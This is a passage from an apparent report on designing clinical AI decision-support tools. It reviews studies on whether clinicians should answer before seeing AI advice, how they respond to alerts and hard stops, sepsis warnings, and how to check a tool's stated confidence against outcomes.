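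The 199 participants were lay people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI and made it fail to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

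When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice from the start removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the cognitive forcing conditions. Cognitive forcing raised correct choices of ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

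Across all meals, counting right and wrong advice together, cognitive forcing made no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. The three forms of cognitive forcing also did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an answer over a 30-second wait. In live care, clinicians may not click to see the advice in the on-demand version, as at Penda, and a paid online task conceals this drawback.

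Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. A correlation gives clearer evidence of a trade-off, as people tended to do best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, fully correct answers after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, and this was also the group whose trust fell. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

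### The dermatology experiment

These findings may not carry over to doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below are from the preprint.

Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. Lay people only had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from a harmless mole, and the AI was right on 10 of the 12. Physicians had the much harder task of entering up to three diagnoses for each photograph, with no medical history. Most of their photographs showed one of four conditions, among them Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 79% of these.

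The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction with its confidence and no explanation
- the prediction with a heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images
- the prediction with written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and prompted it for an explanation, so the written reasons were not the basis for the prediction. The prompt was the same for wrong diagnoses, so GPT-4V generated justifications for those too.

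Half of the design varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first version, they answered, saw the output and answered again. In the AI-first version, they answered with the output in view and then reconsidered with it hidden, so that both groups made two decisions about every photograph.

#### Effect of the order

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval from 1.7 lower to 2.6 higher). Physicians who answered first were 2 points less accurate (from 9 lower to 5 higher). The interval for physicians is wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a clinically important difference.

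Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, whose final answers were correct only on photographs where the AI was correct. Showing the AI's advice first raised their share by an average of 8 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians given written explanations. The 19-point figure, which has circulated as a warning about language models, is a raw difference. Adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics reduces it to 12 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15; the interval runs from 29 points more deference to 4 points less). The increase among lay people is not statistically significant either. Each of the eight combinations of display and order included only about 19 physicians.

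*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, states that clinicians who saw the AI's advice first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The preprint goes further and calls the finding clear evidence for asking for clinicians' judgement first. The finding is better described as weak evidence, in the direction that anchoring would predict.

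The measure could count physicians as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Before seeing any AI output, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of photographs, and the AI was wrong on two or three photographs per physician. If those photographs were no harder than the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still get all of them wrong about three times in four. The study's most reassuring result is that wrong advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, but their accuracy was already so low that it could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students better supports the value of expertise, since the students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

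#### Comparison of explanation types

For lay people the displays had clearly different effects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's output:

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
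| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Average results were better with written reasons because the AI was right five times out of six. With a tool that made more errors, written reasons could lead to worse results than the alternatives.

Physicians improved with every display, by an average of 21.5 points for the leading diagnosis. The bare prediction brought the largest gain (about 26 points) and written reasons the smallest (about 18). This 8-point difference may be noise, since the interval ran from 21 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4 points in favour of written reasons (p = 0.27). Several readers have nonetheless concluded that doctors are better off without explanations. Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, treats the result as settled,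 saying that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The study alone doesn't give buyers good reason to remove explanations from a product.

Written reasons may also have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI.

### Two independent assessments, then a comparison

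Most designs that ask for a first answer leave the clinician to work out what a disagreement with the AI means. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to do this as a partner in diagnosis. The clinician and the model each analyse the case. The model then lists every diagnosis in a table, notes whether the clinician, the AI or both proposed it, and comments on the evidence for and against it. The clinician can then discuss the case with the model before submitting a final answer.

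Seventy US physicians, 39 of them in specialty training, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Forty-three wrote their own answers first, using ordinary resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first and could then ask for the comparison. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence and the proposed next steps.

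| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | not reported |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

(The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI.)

Clinicians scored higher with AI advice than with ordinary resources, whether the advice came before or after their own answer, and chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the items that would decide a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group (p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary results and needs replication, but it is evidence against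 asking for the clinician's answer first.

The model's accuracy probably explains much of this. On its own it scored at least as high as either group of physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Unlike Qazi's group in Pakistan, Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the advice, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians against bad advice, which is the main reason for asking them to do it.

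#### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The trial also exposed a fault that a designer can fix. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The model had instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received the clinician's answer and 3% where it had not.

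A model's advice is less useful as a second opinion if the model has already seen the clinician's answer. If the doctor of the man with the torn aorta types "heart attack", a model that tends to agree with its users may put "heart attack" on its own list, and the doctor will take that as confirmation. A developer can prevent this by running the model on the patient's data alone, storing the result and showing it only after the clinician has answered. A buyer can test a product for this problem by entering one case several times with different first answers and checking whether the advice changes to match them. The test needs repeating because, as Everett and colleagues noticed, the model sometimes gave different diagnoses for identical input.

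### Costs of the extra step

In the Everett trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of them had not followed the procedure, and without their cases the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15% of the time the AI-first group needed. The veterinary radiologists averaged just over three minutes per X-ray in either order. Both experiments made everyone fill in a complete answer sheet, so these figures probably understate the extra time that answering first would take in ordinary work, where clinicians who aren't asked for a first answer may only glance at the advice and click.

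People can also feel slowed down when they are not measurably slower. On a seven-point scale, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rated it 2.5 for making them faster, while those who saw the advice at once rated it 4.2. Those who answered first called the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few people that difference may be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis is tiring in the same way as any interruption.

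Irritation isn't inevitable, however. At least 95% of the physicians in each group of the Everett trial said they would use the tool in their daily work. That may be partly because they had volunteered for an AI study and most had used such tools before. But they also got comments on their own reasoning after giving their first answer, whereas the radiologists got a list of percentages.

The most serious drawback is that clinicians defend what they have written. The eight radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They changed only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI alone was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). The dermatologists in the image-reader study also answered first and rarely corrected themselves when the tool was right, so this procedure may explain some of the under-reliance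 that researchers have recorded when using it.

Physicians in the Everett trial were more willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. This may be because of the written comparison, the requirement to revise or explicitly keep their answer, or the open-ended task, in which adding a diagnosis doesn't mean admitting an error. No study has yet separated the effects of these three features.

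Early advice can prompt caution. When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. The numbers are small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but answering before seeing the advice seems to make people more confident, which is not always good for the patient.

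None of these experiments involved a patient who could get worse while the clinician was typing, so the objection to using this step in emergencies rests on reasoning rather than data, but it is strong. If a child's blood oxygen is dangerously low, asking for the clinician's assessment first delays the warning even when the warning is correct. Many alerts also concern something the clinician was not considering, such as suicide risk in a neurology clinic, so there is no first answer to ask for. The man with chest pain is a borderline case. His doctor can spare ten seconds to type a suspected diagnosis before ordering blood thinners, but not ten minutes to write up three possible diagnoses.

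### When the step is worth its time

The radiologists' results allow a rough calculation. On the findings where experts usually agree, accuracy in the two orders was as follows:

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first cost 2 points when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong. Let *a* be the share of findings on which the AI is right, and *w* the harm of an error after wrong advice relative to an error after right advice. The step then pays, before counting any time, if

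4 × w × (1 − a) > 2 × a

If all errors are equally harmful (w = 1), asking for the clinician's judgement first is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and nobody should buy a tool that inaccurate. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, w has to exceed 4.5. These thresholds are only illustrations, because the differences behind the formula are within the margin of error. But they explain why experiments with accurate AI tend to find no benefit on average. The argument for asking first therefore has to rest on the severity of particular mistakes, such as giving blood thinners to a man with a torn aorta, which could well be more than 4.5 times as harmful as an ordinary diagnostic error.

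On this evidence, a first answer is most likely to be worth asking for under these conditions:

- Wrong advice could lead to serious harm that is hard to undo, as with a dangerous drug, an operation or sending a sick patient home.
- The clinician can answer reasonably well alone. Physicians who are right about one photograph in nine have little independent judgement to protect, and may do better with the advice in front of them.
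- A short delay is safe.
- The answer takes a few seconds, or the clinician's normal work already produces it. A radiologist's draft report is a first answer, and so is a diagnosis typed into the record. Penda's AI Consult comes close to this, though it can also give its view before the clinician has entered a diagnosis.
- The tool forms its advice without access to the clinician's answer and then points out where the two differ.

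Few products will meet these conditions for every patient. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In a hospital, that could mean asking for a diagnosis before the tool comments on an order for blood thinners, but showing the advice at once for a routine prescription. Neither they nor the other researchers tested this selective approach. It would at least limit an obvious workaround, in which a busy clinician types "chest pain" into the box and goes straight to the advice.

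## Requiring the clinician to accept, reject or revise

After showing its advice, a tool can let the doctor continue without responding, or it can require a response, which may be anything from a click to a phone call to the pharmacy. A diagnosis the doctor entered before seeing the advice is not a response to it. The response requirement affects how much attention the advice gets and determines what the hospital can later learn about why staff did or didn't follow it.

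### The ladder of requirements

From weakest to strongest, the usual requirements are as follows, with the chest-pain patient as the example:

| Requirement | What the doctor must do | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The tool displayed "heart attack", and the doctor later ordered something |
| Acknowledge | Close the window or click "OK" | The time of the click, which looks the same whether the doctor agreed, disagreed or never read the text |
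| Accept or reject | Choose one | A verdict on the advice as a whole |
| Revise | Accept, reject or edit the advice, for example by changing a dose or adding a diagnosis | The difference between what the tool proposed and what the doctor chose |
| Give a reason | Type or select a justification, usually for going against the advice | A verdict with an explanation, which may be careful or may be "n/a" |
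| Hard stop | Meet a condition before the order goes through, such as answering a question about back pain | A blocked order, followed by an override, a different order or nothing |

Products often combine these requirements. A hard stop may let the clinician proceed after typing a reason, and a tool can require a click for most alerts and a reason for a few. Tools with similar screens can keep very different records, so it helps to ask for a sample of the log as well as a demonstration when judging a product.

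### What clinicians did with AI Consult's red alerts

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results of the randomised trial that Penda Health ran with PATH. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

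Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so this could be chance. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more). The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a benefit of five per 1,000.

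The tool did improve what clinicians wrote down. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinician had it.

Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts. They rated about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of visits.

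Those percentages imply that the reviewers judged between 65% and 89% of departures from the advice unjustified. Clinicians departed from it, wholly or partly, in 805 visits and followed it fully in the other 195. The reviewers judged 716 decisions unjustified across both groups. If those included all 195 decisions to follow the advice, the other 521 were departures (65% of 805). If they included none of the 195, all 716 were departures (89%).

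In the version of AI Consult that Korom and colleagues described, clinicians had to view and acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Agweyu and colleagues tested version 2.0 and stress that clinicians could accept, modify or disregard its suggestions, with no enforcement. If version 2.0 still required clinicians to acknowledge red alerts, they acknowledged nearly all of them but fully followed only a fifth. Requiring clinicians to open a warning ensures that it appears on screen, but they can still dismiss it without considering whether it applies to the patient.

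Some of the departures may have been more sensible than they looked. The reviewers worked from records, and a clinician may have known that the patient had refused a test or that a medicine was out of stock. "Partly" could also cover a clinician who dealt with the dangerous problem and skipped a minor suggestion. The clinicians' reasons would have settled many of these cases, but an acknowledgement doesn't record them.

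It is less clear that a stricter requirement would have helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues think uneven engagement with the tool may have weakened its effect. But they also excluded people who needed emergency care. Many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In such patients, even a large improvement in clinical reasoning might barely change the failure rate.

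### Why clinicians need to be able to revise advice

In the red-alert review, clinicians most often followed the advice in part, as they did in 573 visits. Neither an "accept" nor a "reject" button would have accurately recorded that response.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians four sepsis cases each, drawn from real records, one without AI advice and three with it. The clinicians thought aloud while deciding on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The advice came from a model called the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 treatments for each state. Each treatment combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had usually done.

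They found four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | Took up some parts of the advice and changed, rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | Either followed the advice completely or overrode it |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

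Even the negotiators made half of their decisions without any influence from the AI. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they agreed with it about fluids or vasopressors, but not both. In 12, they considered the recommended dose but mostly rejected it. Others agreed with the plan but not its timing. One would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor "probably within a couple hours" if the patient didn't respond. An accept-or-reject log would record that as a rejection, although the doctor might be giving exactly the recommended treatment a few hours later.

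The study's response buttons had the same limitation. Participants could choose to start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged, so they revealed their reasoning about doses and timing only by talking. In the button responses, clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they could see its advice and 33% when they couldn't, which makes the tool look almost irrelevant by that measure. Yet agreement with the treatment most senior physicians had chosen without AI fell from 63% to 50% when the advice was visible. That drop could be due to chance, but it fits a tool that shifts people toward compromises. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior majority's choice, only six fully matched the AI's advice.

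Participants who negotiated also rated the advice more useful than the others did, 4.6 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had 24 participants from one hospital system and used cases selected for disagreement, so the exact counts don't mean much. But the behaviour is easy to recognise and would be a problem for any two-button design.

Revising a recommendation also carries a risk. The AI Clinician estimates the value of fluids and vasopressors together, so a doctor who follows its advice on only one of them has chosen a different treatment, which the model may rate much lower. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that partial reliance could affect treatment in ways nobody has determined. A developer could reduce this problem by making the advice editable and recalculating the estimate after each edit. The model already has estimates for many of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor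 doses.

Rejected advice can still be useful. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and AI tools. They found that clinicians who disregarded a prediction often went on to reassess the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. One intensive-care participant described handling a disagreement over fluids by going to the bedside, raising the patient's legs and using ultrasound before deciding how much to give. A "checking first" button would record this more accurately than "reject", and the tool could prompt the clinician again after an hour or two. The man with the torn aorta would benefit from this option, because a doctor who doubts that he is having a heart attack needs a scan more than an immediate decision on the advice.

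### The order of the response buttons

Once there are three or more possible responses, the designer has to put them in some order. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested whether the order matters in an experiment with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians and some other doctors. Each participant looked at a photograph and entered up to three diagnoses. If the AI's suggestion differed, a new page offered three buttons:

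- make the suggestion the leading diagnosis
- add it to the list
- keep the list unchanged.

A random half of the participants saw the buttons in this order and the rest saw them reversed. The order made no significant difference to whether physicians used the suggestion at all. But when "make the suggestion the leading diagnosis" was at the bottom, they chose it 9 percentage points less often and "add it to the list" 9 points more often. Their leading diagnosis was also right less often with that order, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care physicians. The 12-point drop is larger than the average shift in button presses, so either dermatologists shifted more than average or chance accounts for part of the drop.

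Promoting the suggestion helped here because the AI's suggestions were more accurate than the physicians' own leading diagnoses. With a less accurate tool, the same layout would promote more wrong answers. A vendor that puts "accept" first and largest is therefore making a clinical choice, and it should be able to show that the tool is accurate enough on the hospital's own patients to justify that design.

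The middle button protects against some errors by letting an unsure doctor add a suggestion to the list without committing to it. For example, a doctor who had written "aortic dissection" and then saw the AI suggest "heart attack" could add the second diagnosis and still order the scan for the first. In the experiment, when the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When none of their own three diagnoses was right, dermatologists moved the wrong suggestion to the top in 10% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 14%. Physicians might do worse in real use, because participants saw the reference diagnosis after each photograph and so had a chance to learn when to doubt the tool.

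### Asking for a reason

Writing a required reason takes more effort than clicking and leaves a statement that colleagues can read. The best evidence on it comes from antibiotic prompts that didn't use AI. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to discourage clinicians from prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that don't need them. According to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*, the trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

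The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the idea that many of these clinicians already know the guidelines, so more information would change little and social pressure might change more. In the "accountable justification" practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for such an infection had to type a justification into the patient's record. Other practices got emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers, or a prompt suggesting other treatments, and some got a combination.

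MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices that required justifications, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. We can therefore attribute about 7 of the 18 percentage points to the required justification, which is still a large effect for one text box.

The effect faded when the requirement ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that at a follow-up a year later, prescribing had risen again and only the clinicians who had received comparison emails were still doing better than the control group. Having to justify a prescription seems to restrain clinicians mainly while the requirement is in place.

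The guidelines behind these prompts were well established, so Meeker's group could reasonably expect anyone who went against them to justify the decision. AI advice, however, is sometimes wrong about the individual patient. If doctors must give a reason only when they reject the advice, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear the screen. A tired doctor might accept a diagnosis of "heart attack" to avoid typing, so the requirement encourages over-reliance.

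One way around this is to require a reason for the dangerous action instead of the disagreement. The doctor would have to explain why they want to give blood thinners to a man whose pain spreads to his back, whatever diagnosis the tool has suggested. Requiring a reason for both acceptance and rejection would also be fair, but would double the typing. Either way, some staff will find shortcuts. They can avoid a prompt that depends on the recorded diagnosis by recording a different one, or type only a full stop in a free-text box. Reading a sample of the reasons each month would show whether staff are still thinking about them.

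### A hard stop and the treatment it delayed

A hard stop gets much stronger compliance, but it can block treatment that a patient needs. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial their group published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania Health System hospitals and randomly divided nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners into two groups.

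When someone in the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the system blocked the order and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could stop the other drug, phone the pharmacist for an override, or enter one specific reason, preventing a particular type of pneumonia. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians had these options. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already hospital policy.

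The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, and after 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

Monthly checks also turned up four patients harmed or put at risk by the alert:

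- one waited three days for the antibiotic
- one, who was critically ill, didn't get the antibiotic that should have prevented an infection
- two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three.

The alert had fired for only 52 patients, so this was about one in 13. The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the delays, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

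The measure of success contributed to this oversight, because it counted an abandoned order as a desired response whether the doctor had avoided a dangerous combination or given up on an antibiotic the patient urgently needed. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert, since pharmacists could call control-group doctors after the ten minutes had passed. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had yet reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs. Any hospital that installs a hard stop should therefore track what happens after each blocked order and check whether the patient needed the drug.

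An AI tool makes such a block riskier. The warfarin alert relied on a known interaction and still obstructed care for patients who were exceptions. A model that is wrong about the patient would block orders that nobody had reason to question. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom says hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

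### TREWS and the meaning of a prompt response

Some tools get clinicians to answer without forcing them to. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which five Johns Hopkins hospitals introduced from 2018 onwards, uses machine learning to detect sepsis. It puts an icon in the clinician's patient list and never interrupts. A clinician who clicks the icon sees why the system flagged the patient and is asked whether the patient has sepsis now. Over two years, clinicians entered an answer for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours.

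That rate is much higher than the 4% response to Vanderbilt's passive mark about suicide risk. Several differences could explain the gap. Emergency doctors look for sepsis every day, whereas neurologists don't usually screen for suicide. The hospitals also trained staff before switching the system on and sent out weekly summaries of its use. The alerts were often right, too, with clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but TREWS at least shows that a busy hospital can get a considered answer from clinicians without a pop-up.

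The clinicians' answers also provided useful information that a log of acknowledgements would not have contained. Among evaluated patients who had sepsis, clinicians had confirmed 71%. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms, and during evening and night shifts. A hospital can respond to these patterns with training or extra staff.

In a 2022 analysis of patients with sepsis, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers call this an association, so it is not enough to conclude that hospitals should make a prompt response compulsory. Freethink gives one possible explanation, which is that a patient whose alert waited for hours may have had an overwhelmed care team,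 and that lowers the chance of survival with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 500 sepsis patients are on quiet wards, where 10% die, and 500 are on overwhelmed wards, where 20% die. Staff promptly answer 80% of alerts on the quiet wards and 40% on the overwhelmed wards, but answering an alert has no effect on any patient's outcome.

| | Quiet wards | Overwhelmed wards | Deaths overall |
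|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| Late or no answer | 100 patients, 10 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 24% lower after a prompt answer, even though answering prevented no deaths. The difference comes from confounding, in which a third factor, here workload, affects both the response and the outcome. Obvious cases could have a similar effect, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, but might have ordered them just as fast without the tool.

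The TREWS researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could, so their result is more informative than the invented one. But they could adjust only for what the records captured, and the study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late answers. Prompt treatment of sepsis matters, and TREWS may well have helped patients get treated sooner. Making the button compulsory is a different intervention, because it would make clinicians on overwhelmed wards click faster without adding nurses.

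### Too little force and too much

If clinicians don't have to respond to advice, they can dismiss correct advice without leaving a record. After the infant with low blood oxygen died at Penda, investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. Without a record, a hospital can't tell whether the problem lies in the display, staff training or the model, and it may pay to fix the wrong one. The developer also doesn't learn why clinicians reject advice, which could show where the model fails.

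Requiring a response to every alert produces a log that looks excellent but hides alert fatigue. When the requirement blocks an order, a clinician tired of prompts may give up on treatment the patient needs.

Recorded responses also affect who gets the blame. According to the University of Birmingham, clinicians in the Kenyan trial "retained responsibility for all diagnosis, prescribing and referral decisions". That is reasonable when they are free to use their judgement, but an accept-or-reject log can count against them whether they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. A vendor could cite either response after an injury, even if the screen gave the clinician five seconds and no useful information. Clinicians who expect this may accept doubtful advice because following the tool looks easier to defend.

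Some of this is avoidable. The log can store exactly what the screen displayed, how long it was open and which alternatives the clinician could choose, so that a reviewer can see the conditions under which the clinician responded. Hospitals can also tell staff in advance whether they will use the records to fix the tool or to assess individuals. If the records are used to assess individuals, clinicians will probably be much less honest in the reasons they type.

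### Matching the force to the alert

How much force an alert deserves depends on the harm it could prevent and on its precision, the share of alerts that are right. Take a design that holds up an order. Let *p* be the precision, *H* the harm prevented when a correct alert stops the order, and *D* the harm done when a wrong alert delays it. The design does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × D

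Vanderbilt's suicide screening produced about 29 false alerts for each correct one. At that rate, making clinicians respond before they can continue is justified only if a false alarm does less than 1/29 of the harm that a correct alert prevents. This calculation overstates the case for requiring a response, because it assumes that every correct alert changes what the clinician does and ignores the fatigue that false alarms cause.

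In practice, the numbers will be rough and a simple grid is enough to start with:

| | Alert is usually right | Alert is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It could prevent serious, lasting harm | Require the clinician to accept, revise or reject, with a short reason for the dangerous action; use a hard stop only if there is almost never a good exception | Interrupt and ask for one quick choice, but don't block the order |
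| It could prevent minor or reversible harm | Show the advice with optional buttons to accept or edit it | Require nothing, and consider removing the alert |

No trial has compared all these requirements with the same AI tool, so the grid is a judgement based on separate studies, most of them on rule-based alerts. The hospital should measure the tool's precision on its own patients by running it silently for a few weeks, and later recheck both the precision and how clinicians respond. The warfarin alert had begun to lose its effect after three months, and a requirement that clinicians have learned to click through takes time without protecting anyone.

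For the man with chest pain, the interface has more reason to require a response about the blood thinners than about the diagnosis. The doctor can dismiss "heart attack" freely, but ordering blood thinners could bring up one question, whether the pain spreads to the back. If the doctor answers "yes", the system would recommend a scan of the aorta before the first dose. The doctor should be able to override that recommendation on the same screen in a few seconds by giving a reason, because another patient with the same answer may be having a heart attack and need the drug at once.

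## Finding out whether the tool's confidence can be trusted

An alert's precision describes the whole tool, whereas "heart attack: 80%" describes an individual patient. Before displaying such a figure, a hospital should establish what the probability refers to and whether it matches its own patients' outcomes.

Similar-looking percentages can mean different things. A risk model's 80% is usually the chance of an event, such as sepsis within a day. A language model's 80% is its estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. An image classifier may divide 100% among the conditions on a fixed list, so its 80% makes sense only if the right condition is on the list. Some products show a score out of 100 that isn't a probability, and someone has to convert it into a probability before anyone can check it against outcomes.

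### Calibration and how to measure it

Let *Y* be 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and 0 otherwise. A tool is calibrated if, for every figure *p* it produces,

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

If the tool is well calibrated, 80% of all the patients who get "80%" should turn out to be having a heart attack. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, contrast this group-level standard with a stricter one, which they consider practically unachievable, under which the figure is right for every combination of patient characteristics. A well-calibrated 80% can therefore be far too high for a man whose pain spreads to his back, if most of the other patients who got 80% had ordinary chest pain.

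To test calibration, the hospital groups past cases by the tool's stated confidence and counts how often the tool was right. The counts here are invented:

| Average stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 points too low |
| 65% | 200 | 130 | 65% | none |
| 75% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5 points too high |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points too high |
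| 95% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 15 points too high |

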